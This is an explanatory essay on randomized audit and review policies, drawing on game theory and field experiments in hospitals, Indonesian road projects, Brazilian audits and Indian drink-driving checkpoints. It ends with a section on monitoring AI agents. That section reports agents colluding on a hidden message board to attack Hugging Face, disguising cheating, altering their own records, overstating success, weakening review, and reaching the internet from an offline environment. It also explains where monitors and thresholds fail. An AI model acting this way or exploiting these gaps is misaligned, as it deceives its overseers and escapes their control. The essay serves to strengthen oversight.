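Finding the best probabilities for a given penalty is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. Choosing the penalty at the same time is harder, because the penalty and the probabilities are multiplied together. Trying a range of penalties can be very slow if the overseer needs a precise answer. Blocki and colleagues found a reasonably fast algorithm that gets as close to the optimum as the overseer wants.

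The first version of the model has a single audit that can go to any target. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) adds several inspectors who can each audit only certain targets. A manager might review only their own direct reports, for example, and a finance specialist might not be able to judge a privacy complaint. If only three inspectors can audit a group of ten targets, the audit probabilities for those ten can't add up to more than three. Similarly, the firm's 200 daily reviews protect it less if half its reviewers can't read foreign invoices, because a clerk could send the stolen money abroad.

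### Alerts at a hospital

Overseers often sort suspicious actions into types of alert and review the most serious type first. This resembles a fixed cutoff, since they may never reach the less serious types. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when potential attackers know the order.

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff open patient records about 1.8 million times on a working day, and the system raises more than 30,000 alerts, far more than privacy officials can investigate. Yan and colleagues therefore designed a policy that sets a maximum budget for each type of alert, so that no one type can use up all the reviewers' time. The policy also randomizes the order in which reviewers go through the types.

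They first tried this on a small artificial example with four types of alert, an average of 19 alerts a day and enough time for two reviews. An attacker gains between 3.4 and 4.3 from an undetected violation, depending on the type. The best policy allows at most one review per type and chooses among four orders:

| Order in which reviewers take the types | Probability |
|---|---|
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 38% |
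| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 36% |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 14% |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | 12% |

On most days only the first two types in the order get a review. Type 4, the most valuable to an attacker, gets one 64% of the time, while type 1, the least valuable, gets one 38% of the time. Type 1 also produces more alerts. Allowing for this, the chance of review is roughly 7% for a type 1 violation and 17% for a type 4 violation. Here too, the chance of review rises with what the attacker can gain.

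Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, even when the order is fixed. Yan and colleagues used an approximate method that reduces the budgets step by step and keeps any change that helps. In the artificial example, it came within about 1% of the optimum after checking 2.5% of the possible budgets.

They then used 28 working days of Vanderbilt's records from 2017, which contained 48.6 million accesses. They removed repeat visits by the same employee to the same patient's record on the same day, which made up almost 80% of the accesses. They defined seven types of alert based on signs that the employee might know the patient, such as a shared surname, address or department. These types produced about 420 alerts a day on average. For the test, they randomly selected 50 employees and 50 patients from those involved in alerts, and assumed that each of these employees was a potential attacker.

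They compared their policy with three simpler ones:

- reviewers go through the types in a random order, with budgets from the approximate method
- the budgets are random, but the order is the best one for those budgets
- reviewers always start with the type most valuable to an attacker and finish it before moving on.

The new policy did better than all three. With 90 or more reviews a day (about a fifth of the alerts), it deterred every attacker in the test. Always reviewing the most valuable type of alert first tended to do very badly, because attackers could predict which alerts reviewers wouldn't reach. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test with 1,000 German credit applications and five types of fraud alert.

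The test shows how much harm a predictable order can do, but hospitals shouldn't rely on the figure of 90 reviews. Yan and colleagues chose the attackers' gains and penalties and didn't test how much the results depend on them. They also assumed that each attacker knows the policy, calculates correctly and makes only one attempt. An employee who looks up a former partner's record out of jealousy may not know the policy, may miscalculate and may try more than once.

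## Secret and unpredictable review: theory and field experiments

An overseer could also keep the review rule secret, so that anyone who wanted to exploit it would have to guess. Secrecy and randomness both make reviews harder to predict, but they work differently, and a firm that confuses them may be less safe than it thinks. The firm with 10,000 payments a day could do any of the following:

- choose one cutoff, such as $5,000, and tell nobody what it is
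- draw a new cutoff at random for every payment
- announce the chance of review for each size of payment, then select payments at random with those chances.

### A random cutoff and a review schedule

Drawing a new cutoff for every payment has the same effect as following a review schedule. If the firm reviews a payment of size x whenever the cutoff, T, is x or less, the payment's chance of review is

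π(x) = P(T ≤ x).

Every method of drawing T therefore produces a schedule, and any schedule in which the chance of review never falls as payments get larger can be produced by some method of drawing T. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, note the same equivalence for any rule that accepts or rejects people. An overseer can publish a list of fixed rules and pick one at random, or publish each person's chance of acceptance.

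The equal-haul schedule for this firm was x / (x + $14,050). To follow it, a computer can pick a random number u between 0 and 1 for each payment and set

T = $14,050 · u / (1 − u).

Half of these cutoffs are above $14,050, and a tenth are below about $1,560.

The firm has to draw a new cutoff for every payment. If it drew only once a day, each payment would have the same chance of review, but the workload would be too uneven to manage. On 58% of days the cutoff would be above $10,000 and the reviewers would have no honest payments to check. About one day in 140, it would be below $100 and they would have to check all 10,000. A clerk who saw one $4,000 payment go through without review in the morning could also safely submit fourteen more that afternoon.

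### What an agent can learn

A fixed secret cutoff has the same problem until the firm changes it. Suppose the clerk thinks there is a 22% chance that the cutoff is $4,000 or less. His first stolen payment of $4,000 is as risky as it would be under the equal-haul schedule. But if it goes through, he knows that every other payment of that size will too. The chance that all fifteen payments get through is therefore 78%, compared with 2% if the firm draws a new cutoff for each payment.

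An agent may not even need to take that first risk. Suppose the company with the $10,000 limit on purchase orders had kept it secret, and a buyer knew only that it was between $5,000 and $15,000. The buyer could place a genuine order for $10,000, see whether anyone reviewed it, then place another halfway along the remaining range, and so on. After seven orders, the buyer would know the limit to within $80 without having done anything wrong.

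Testing a random rule this way would reveal roughly how often the company reviews orders of each size, but not whether it will review the next order.

Secret cutoffs also leak, because reviewers know them and some reviewers change jobs or have friends in other departments. Braverman and Garg consider secrecy impractical for this reason, and because the public increasingly wants to know how such rules work. A cutoff stops working as soon as it leaks, possibly without the overseer noticing. Leaks do much less damage to a schedule that the overseer designed for agents who already knew it, since the overseer only has to hide each random draw until the agent can no longer change the action.

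A fixed secret cutoff works better than a public one against someone who acts once, has no inside information and can't test the cutoff first. It works much less well against a compromised employee who makes payments every day.

### Random review when people can change their scores

Randomness also helps when people know a rule and adjust their actions to suit it. Braverman and Garg give an example in which half of applicants score 1 and are unqualified, and the other half score 2 and are qualified. An applicant who raises their score from 1 to 2 gives up half of what acceptance is worth. Every fixed rule ends up accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, so it judges half of the applicants correctly. If the overseer instead accepts everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1, nobody gains by changing their score, and the overseer is right 75% of the time.

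The firm that gives payments a risk score from 0 to 100 can use the same idea. In the earlier example, avoiding a review was worth $2,000 to the person submitting the payment, and lowering the score cost $100 per point. Since $100 is 5% of $2,000, nobody gains by lowering a score if the chance of review rises by no more than five percentage points for each point of score. The firm could therefore raise the chance of review steadily from 0% at a score of 60 to 100% at a score of 80.

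The table assumes one payment at each score and a firm that wants to review those with true scores of 70 or more.

| Rule | Payments of 70 or more that escape | Payments below 70 that get a review | Total cost to senders of payments below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 70 | 19 | 0 | $0 |
| Cutoff of 51 | 0 | 0 | $19,000 |
| Chance rising from 60 to 80 | 2.75 on average | 2.25 on average | $4,500 |

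The rising chance of review leads to a few mistakes in each direction, but it avoids most of the escapes that the first cutoff allows and most of the expense of the second.

Braverman and Garg proved a general version of this. They define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on changing their scores. Under fairly mild assumptions about costs, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to change their score. The proof applies only to a single score, and only when the overseer cares about that spending at least as much as about accuracy.

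If people can freely change their scores, they have a reason to do so whenever the chance of review rises at all with the score. The firm can avoid this only by ignoring the score, as it did with fixed cutoffs.

### Reasons to announce a random rule

A good random rule still works when agents know it, so the overseer can publish it. One reason to publish it is that a review rate deters only people who believe it.

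Random review also raises a fairness concern, because two employees can submit identical orders and only one gets reviewed. Braverman and Garg point out that the law may forbid such unequal treatment in some decisions, such as accepting an applicant. It is easier to defend for a review, which an honest person will usually pass, especially if the odds are public and an outsider can check the draw.

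A binding announcement also stops the overseer from changing its rule later, as with inspector leadership. Suppose the rising schedule works and everyone submits true scores. The firm then has an incentive to stop reviewing payments with a score of 65 and to review all those with a score of 75. Braverman and Garg proved that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, an overseer who hasn't committed to the random rule can do better by departing from it once people have chosen their scores.

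Braverman and Garg suggest limiting what the overseer can see, because this is easier to stick to than a promise to ignore information. The firm's software could, for example, add a random amount to each score and show reviewers only the result. Reviewers could then apply a plain cutoff to the altered scores, and each payment's chance of review would still rise gradually with its true score. They also found cases in which such noise made a rule fairer to a minority for whom changing a score was harder or easier than for everyone else.

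### When to say where reviews will fall

An overseer can announce the odds of review without announcing which actions will be reviewed. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding drivers to study how much teachers should reveal about an exam. He argues that incentives need to be concentrated on people who find it hard to do what the overseer wants, so teachers should tell students who find learning hard exactly what the exam will require.

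Suppose the police can patrol ten miles of a 100-mile road, and a driver gains $5 by speeding over any one mile. If the patrols are hidden and the fine is $100, speeding costs an average of $10 a mile, so drivers obey everywhere. If the fine is $30, speeding costs an average of $3 a mile, so drivers speed everywhere. In that case the police would do better to announce where they are, because drivers would obey on at least those ten miles.

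Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, showed that police with various aims may do best by alternating at random between ordinary policing and short periods of intense surveillance. They found support for this in traffic data from the Belgian police. Suppose, for example, that drivers obey only when the chance of a check is at least 20%, and the police can manage 10% on average. Spreading the checks evenly deters nobody, but concentrating them on a random half of days, at 20%, and telling drivers which days those are deters them half the time.

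This seems to favour a public cutoff for agents whom a thin spread of reviews won't deter. But concentrating reviews works best when the agent can't move the harm elsewhere. A driver who slows down for ten miles doesn't usually compensate by speeding more on other roads, whereas the clerk can split a theft into payments below the cutoff. For this firm, that means announcing only that it will review every ruinously large payment.

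### Announced audits of village roads

Field experiments can test whether people respond to such announcements. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money, typically about $8,800. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. After the villages received their funding, but before they started building, Olken told a randomly chosen group of them that auditors would certainly come and read out their findings at a public meeting.

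Olken measured theft by comparing what each village claimed to have spent on its road with an estimate of what the road actually cost. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Some material always gets lost in construction, so he also built four short test roads to find out how much.

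In villages without the announcement, 27.7% of the reported spending on the main items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with it. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since most estimates are close to eight or nine percentage points but one analysis of the roads alone gives only 4.8. Nearly all of the fall came from villages using more of the materials and labour they had reported. The reported prices were already accurate, and they are easier to check than the amount of gravel under a road.

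The auditors made their final visits only after the engineers had measured the roads. Villages that had already been audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first audit. This suggests that the threat of being audited made the difference, rather than the audits themselves.

About a fifth of the money still went missing in villages where an audit was certain. The auditors found some fault in 90% of the villages, but mostly missing receipts or incorrect procedures, which rarely amount to proof of theft. Prosecutions were also rare. Announcing the audit reduced missing spending more, to about 6%, where the village head faced re-election within two years. Raising the chance of review to 100% therefore has only a modest effect if reviewers can't prove what they suspect or nobody faces consequences.

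Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken thought that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit for much less money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) describes a Brazilian experiment by Zamboni and Litschig that makes this plausible. In May 2009 the federal audit office told 120 local governments that it would draw 30 of them for an audit in a year's time. This raised their chance of being audited by about 20 percentage points, and the share of their purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

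In Indonesia, missing spending fell by about 30% after the risk of being audited rose by 96 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different things in different countries, but it suggests that raising the risk of an audit has more effect when that risk is low than when it is already high.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Those 120 governments already faced random audits, because Brazil has chosen local governments for audit by public lottery since 2003. The audit office holds the draw alongside the national lottery, and every municipality with up to 500,000 people is eligible. By February 2015, the office had carried out 2,241 audits. The chance of selection in any one lottery averaged 1.3%, but over a mayor's four-year term it ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state.

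Avis and colleagues compared municipalities undergoing their first audit with others in the same lottery that had already had one. Since the lottery was random, the two groups should otherwise have been alike. Auditors found 7.9% fewer corrupt acts in the previously audited municipalities. The two groups showed no clear difference in ordinary mismanagement, such as badly completed forms.

This is surprising at first, because an earlier draw doesn't make a later one more likely, and a municipality that has just been audited is even exempt for a period that has ranged from three to twelve lotteries. But the mayors didn't really know the odds, because the audit office held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others, depending on the federal budget. Avis and colleagues infer that mayors judged the risk partly from what they had seen, and that an audit made it seem greater.

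The effect on neighbours supports this explanation. Each additional audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with a local AM radio station and by 10.4% in places with local television. Neighbours' audits had no detectable effect in places without local media to report them.

An audit increased the chance of a later police crackdown or conviction by about 20%. In a model that Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, mayors' fear of legal punishment accounted for 72% of the fall in corruption.

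They also used the model to predict the effect of letting every municipality learn about its neighbours' audits. The predicted effect was small, because some mayors would find they had underestimated the risk and others that they had overestimated it. An overseer who announces the true review rate should expect the same mixed result. Publishing the rate will help most when people think reviews are rarer than they are. If staff believe the firm reviews half of all payments when it reviews 2%, an honest announcement could make theft more tempting, although staff would probably find out eventually.

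Auditors examine the previous three or four years of spending, so a mayor who steals during the temporary exemption can still face an audit of that money later. A firm could do the same by including old payments in its random reviews. A clerk who waited until the reviewers had finished for the day could then still be caught later. This helps deter theft but doesn't help recover the money, which may be gone by the time anyone looks.

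### Fixed and rotating checkpoints

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test of predictability. The researchers worked with police in the Indian state of Rajasthan on a campaign against drink-driving in 2010 and 2011. Police chiefs ranked the three best places in their area to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then always set up their checkpoint at the best place, on the best day of the week if possible. Others rotated among all three places on random days. A control group of stations ran no campaign, and drivers in those areas almost never met a checkpoint.

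Across all the stations with checkpoints, nighttime accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25% during the campaign and the following three months. Most of this came from the rotating checkpoints, which reduced accidents by 35% and deaths by 36%. The fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The difference between the two methods is statistically clear for accidents but not for deaths. In their abstract, Banerjee and colleagues attribute the 17% and 25% reductions to rotating checkpoints alone, but their detailed results give those figures for all the stations with checkpoints.

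The number of arrests would have been a poor measure of how well the checkpoints worked. At fixed checkpoints, the police caught fewer drunk drivers per night as the weeks passed. Accidents hardly changed, so many of those drivers were probably taking another road, though the drop in arrests might have looked like success. At rotating checkpoints, the police kept catching about as many drunk drivers as before, even though two of the three locations were expected to be worse for catching them.

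Drivers moving to unguarded roads doesn't explain all the results. At the end of the campaign, the police ran a final checkpoint at the second-best place in each area. Stations that had used rotating checkpoints caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than control stations did. Stations that had used fixed checkpoints caught 32% fewer, although they had never checked that road before. Drivers who saw police on the main road may have assumed that the second road was risky too. This effect faded after about 39 days.

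Drivers in Rajasthan learned about the police campaign only by encountering it. Banerjee and colleagues estimated how they learned and then simulated other campaigns. For drivers who started out knowing as little as these did, the best campaign would last 100 days, giving them time to find out that the police were checking every road. For drivers who already knew how long and how intensively the police would check, the best campaign would last only 20 days and put 90% of its checkpoints on the drivers' preferred road. How much an overseer should spread its reviews therefore depends on what agents already know. Applying the 90% figure to a clerk would be risky, however, because it comes from a model of people choosing whether to drive home drunk.

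### When frequent visits backfire

Each review also gives the agent a chance to study the reviewer. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019) reports an experiment with market sellers in Chile who illegally sold Pacific hake, a critically endangered species according to an earlier version, *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (2018). Inspectors visited some sellers on a predictable schedule and others on an unpredictable one, and visited some more often than others. People posing as customers checked every day whether the sellers still had illegal fish.

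Unpredictable visits reduced illegal sales more than predictable ones. Surprisingly, frequent visits worked less well than infrequent ones. They should have stopped sellers from moving their illegal trade to other days or markets, but they also let sellers learn more quickly how to cheat.

Random selection hides when a review will happen, but not what the reviewer does. Suppose a firm reviews 10% of a clerk's payments and its reviewers recognise half of the stolen ones they review, so each theft has a 5% chance of detection. If the firm doubles its reviews to 20%, but the clerk learns from the extra reviews which documents satisfy the reviewers and they now recognise only a fifth of the stolen payments they review, the chance of detection falls to 4%. The firm could limit what the clerk learns by varying what its reviewers ask for and by checking some payments without telling the clerk.

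Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also tried an information campaign to discourage customers from buying the fish. It was two-thirds as effective as the best inspection schedule and almost as cost-effective. The government chose to expand the campaign because it was easier to run. An employer may have similar options that leave the clerk less to learn about the reviewers, such as asking suppliers to confirm their bank details.

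### Judgement and chance

Random selection is useful because nobody can anticipate it, but it ignores what the reviewers know. Suppose 50 of a firm's 1,000 suppliers are dishonest and its reviewers can investigate 100. They would find five dishonest suppliers on average by choosing at random, while experienced reviewers who chose the 100 most suspicious might find 20.

That advantage lasts only while the dishonest suppliers can't work out what makes reviewers suspicious. If reviewers always choose new companies to review, for instance, a fraudster can buy an old one. The other 30 dishonest suppliers also have nothing to fear if they know they don't look suspicious.

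Reviewers who choose their own targets can also take bribes to look elsewhere. Olken warned that villages might find it easier to bribe auditors they dealt with repeatedly, and suggested rotating them. Brazil's audit office goes further by picking municipalities by lottery and randomly choosing which projects the auditors will examine. Auditors who find clear evidence of corruption outside those projects must ask the central office before looking into it. They surely miss some corruption this way, but a bribe is worth less when an individual auditor can't decide where to look.

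In the Rajasthan experiment, the police chiefs used what they knew to choose three promising places, and the rotating checkpoints moved among them on a random schedule. The fixed checkpoints relied on the same knowledge but did worse because drivers could predict them. The success of the rotating checkpoints doesn't show that the police could have ignored that knowledge, because choosing roads at random from the whole area would have put them on quiet roads on many evenings.

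The firm could split its 100 investigations similarly, using 70 on the suppliers its reviewers find most suspicious and 30 on suppliers drawn at random from the rest. If the reviewers' judgement is as good as before, this finds about 15 dishonest suppliers instead of 20. In return, each of the other 930 suppliers has about a 3% chance of being investigated, and the firm can estimate how many dishonest suppliers its reviewers miss. It should move more investigations to the random draw if suppliers seem to be learning what reviewers look for.

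### Wrongdoing that auditors don't check

An agent who can't predict which actions will be reviewed may still know which kinds of action are never reviewed. The Indonesian auditors examined the accounts and the road, but not who had worked on it. In villages with an announced audit, relatives of the project head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were about eight points more likely. These differences are large, since only about 30% of all surveyed households had someone with a paid job on the road.

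Olken thought it more likely that project heads hired relatives out of favouritism than because they trusted them to work hard, though he called the evidence only suggestive. Officials looking for reliable workers should also have hired more people with many social ties in the village, but hiring of such people did not clearly increase. Relatives of officials were also more likely to get the better-paid jobs.

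He found a similar limit to checks by villagers. In some villages he sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials explained their spending. Missing spending on labour fell by between 14 and 22 percentage points, but missing spending on materials, a much larger part of the budget, didn't change. Workers who came to the meetings seem to have defended their own wages, while nobody had the same personal interest in the materials.

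In Rajasthan, daytime accidents rose somewhat in areas with rotating checkpoints. The rise could be due to chance, or some people may have started travelling earlier to avoid the evening checks. By contrast, Avis and colleagues checked whether Brazilian mayors had simply become better at hiding corruption after an audit, and found no support for this.

When an overseer finds that misconduct has shifted, it has to decide whether the new problem is as bad as the old one. It may well be an improvement if a road gets all its gravel but the project head hires a few too many relatives. A clerk who stops forging invoices and starts stealing the same amount through customer refunds leaves the firm no better off, and the firm will find out only if some of its random reviews cover refunds.

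## Reviewing the actions of AI agents

An AI agent that writes code, runs commands and sends messages can cause harm in more ways than a clerk with a payment form, and most of its actions have no amount to compare with a cutoff. Companies that run such agents therefore have to give the actions a score. An automated monitor, usually another AI model, reads what an agent did and rates how suspicious it looks, and a person reviews only the actions that score above a threshold.

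According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for the agents that developers use internally. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

### How an action reaches a person

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a staged monitoring system. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything worrying to AI investigators, which cost more to run and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that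 monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response. If each layer decides which sessions to pass on, each has its own cutoff, and the share of harmful sessions that gets through them all is the product of the shares each passes on. Suppose three layers pass on 90%, 80% and 80% of the harmful sessions they receive, and the person at the end recognises 70% of those that arrive. The system then catches only about 40% of harmful sessions. A developer that published only the 90% figure would make its monitoring look more than twice as effective as it is.

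Monitors also have to cover the agent's activity. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools. An agent in an unmonitored run had no chance of being reviewed, whatever it did.

### The highest scores and a random share of the rest

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 sessions a day and its staff can read 200. If the staff read only the 200 with the highest scores, they learn nothing about the other 99,800.

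The company could instead split the work, as the firm could with its supplier investigations, so that staff read the top 160 sessions and draw 40 at random from the rest. Suppose 50 harmful sessions a day score too low to reach the top 160. Each day's random draw has only a 2% chance of including any of them, so it's almost useless for stopping a particular act. Over a year, though, staff would read 14,600 randomly drawn sessions and could expect to find about seven harmful ones, which would let the company estimate that it misses roughly 50 a day. Even if staff found none in a year, the company could still be missing about 20 a day.

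The random share can be much larger if an automated investigator reads it. If it reads 5% of the low-scoring sessions and recognises half of the harmful ones it sees, it has about a 72% chance of catching at least one of the 50 each day. This assumes that its mistakes are independent, but if the 50 sessions all came from the same model doing much the same thing, an investigator that missed one would probably miss the others. An investigator built from that model might also share its blind spots, so people should still review some of the random share.

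OpenAI audits current internal traffic to evaluate its monitors. Such an audit is most informative if it takes a separate sample of the traffic each layer discarded, because the company can then see which layer's cutoff is missing harmful cases.

### Agents that don't fear a penalty

Random checks on taxpayers and clerks work mainly through fear of a penalty. A company can stop an AI agent, retrain the model or withdraw it, but the agent may not treat any of this as a loss.

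The best evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some took part in experiments that risked failing their own task to produce information for the others. An agent like this puts little weight on what happens to itself, so under the deterrence condition, stopping it would take a chance of detection close to 100%.

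However, the agents did care about being found out. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify improperly obtained answers. This belief didn't stop them from cheating, but it led them to put much of their joint work into making the cheating look legitimate. This was one incident in a hacking test, and agents doing office work may behave differently.

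*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes break-ins by Anthropic's own models partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An agent that has convinced itself an action is acceptable has no reason to weigh the penalty for it.

This favours requiring review of actions that would do serious and irreversible harm before they take effect. Random review is still useful if the company responds to a discovery by stopping every agent that might be involved. Stopping only one of 700 cooperating agents would hardly have set back their common project.

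### Many agents with one aim

A company that kept a separate total for each agent would also have seen little of that project. The 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, but that was only about 58 each. A total for the shared service that carried this traffic would have included all of it, with over a thousand messages and files in the first few hours.

If many agents may be cooperating, the company should add up activity by the service they use or the outside system they contact, rather than by agent. A cumulative test could then pick up a rise in activity even if no single agent did much. The company would need to know what normal traffic looks like, since honest agents use shared services too. Similar behaviour is weak evidence of cooperation, because copies of one model with similar tasks will often do similar things independently.

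Random review is more likely to catch a large conspiracy of agents than a lone thief or a conspiracy that has just begun. METR sampled 30 agents' records at random and found that nine of the agents had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 30,000, a random sample of 75 records would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,200 agents that used the board. When only 50 agents had found the board, the chance would have been about 12%.

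### Too much for people to read

Even after the attack, people could not read every record. METR's investigators had about 1,300, all extremely long, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which would be about $300 per record if all of it had gone toward reading them. A company couldn't spend anything close to that on each of 100,000 ordinary sessions a day.

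High volume also means that rare misconduct adds up to many cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI judge to examine 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The judge looked for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission, for example by adding unauthorised code to a project or falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved it. It found severe cases in 1.9% of sessions from a public collection and 0.0% of those at Transluce, the organisation that ran the study. At 1.9%, the company with 100,000 daily sessions would have 1,900 severe cases a day, over nine times as many as its staff could read.

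At this scale, the company has to automate the adding up and most of the random checks. It should reserve its staff for doubtful cases, a small random sample and the most important decisions.

### Tired reviewers

People who approve one harmless request after another may start approving them without looking, which is known as approval fatigue. How often they encounter a real problem can vary widely. Zhang also looked for agents that seriously overstated their success, such as one that reported converting a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. The judge found such overstatements in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own.

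Suppose a monitor catches 80% of such cases and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions. About 59% of its alerts would be real at the public collection's rate, but only about 7% at Transluce's. A reviewer at Transluce would dismiss about 13 false alarms for every real case, and could easily come to expect the next alert to be false too.

Lowering the cutoff can reduce the number of harmful actions that people catch. Suppose the day's top 20 alerts contain 60% of the harmful actions, and a reviewer with 20 alerts recognises 80% of those. The reviewer catches 48% of all harmful actions. If the company sends 200 alerts instead, they might contain 95% of the harmful actions, but a reviewer who recognises only 20% of those catches 19% of the total.

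A company can measure how well reviewers recognize harmful actions by planting known cases among the real alerts. OpenAI already tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it could use the same material to test reviewers. If reviewers see 100 planted cases in a month and catch 60, the company knows roughly how far to trust their approvals. Planted cases may also keep reviewers attentive, since reviewers can no longer assume that every alert is false.

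Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to override or stop the system, and to remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias). For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two reviewers who each catch half of all errors would together catch 75% if they judge independently, but the second adds nothing if both simply trust the system's score.

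The article calls for oversight that fits the system's risk, autonomy and context, but it doesn't set a share of decisions that people must review. That seems sensible because reviewers tire quickly. This is also a reason to limit mandatory human review to a short list of actions, and a random sample should be small enough for people to read properly.

### Harmful steps that look ordinary

A monitor that scores each action separately can miss harm that only appears when the actions are combined. Deleting a test and summarizing finished work are both normal parts of programming, but the agent in Zhang's example misled its user because its summary didn't match what it had done. OpenAI's investigators examine the full sequence of activity, combining the steps by their meaning rather than their size.

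A company can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a threshold that even the smallest violation crosses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out how the company contains models during research. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, and if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically stops the job. A short question to an outside chatbot looks harmless, but it is a clear breach when it comes from a computer that should be offline, so an agent can't stay beneath the threshold by keeping its messages short.

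That case occurred on 20 September 2026. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the agent kept working for about two and a half hours before the company stopped it. A faster monitor would have saved 15 minutes at most. OpenAI has since described a central control that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not the researcher's own program includes a way to stop. When the system doesn't stop a job automatically, people still have to decide to give the order, which can take much longer.

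### When the monitor can't see the problem

Harm may be getting harder for monitors to recognise. Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that one of its newer models, Claude Mythos 5.2, was much better than earlier ones at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

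The record may also be false. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, although only on a small scale. A company should therefore keep records that its agents can't change, just as a firm should take payment amounts from its bank.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which Lindsey writes for, is developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic already uses some of them, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The monitors may still add a lot as a second check, because they are likely to miss different things than monitors that read text do.

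### Review before wider use

OpenAI also requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moves from isolated research to use by staff, and another before release. An agent can't avoid these reviews by making its actions smaller. The first move may deserve the closer review, because it gives the model access to the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk.

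OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for safety documentation even earlier, before a developer continues any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Mandatory review is practical here because developers make so few of these decisions. Reviewers can spend weeks on one training run, even though they couldn't read 100,000 sessions a day.

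The reviewers will rely partly on what the monitors found at the previous stage. If staff read only the highest-scoring sessions, a model that kept its scores low would have a clean record when the review began. The random sample gives reviewers some evidence about the lower-scoring sessions.
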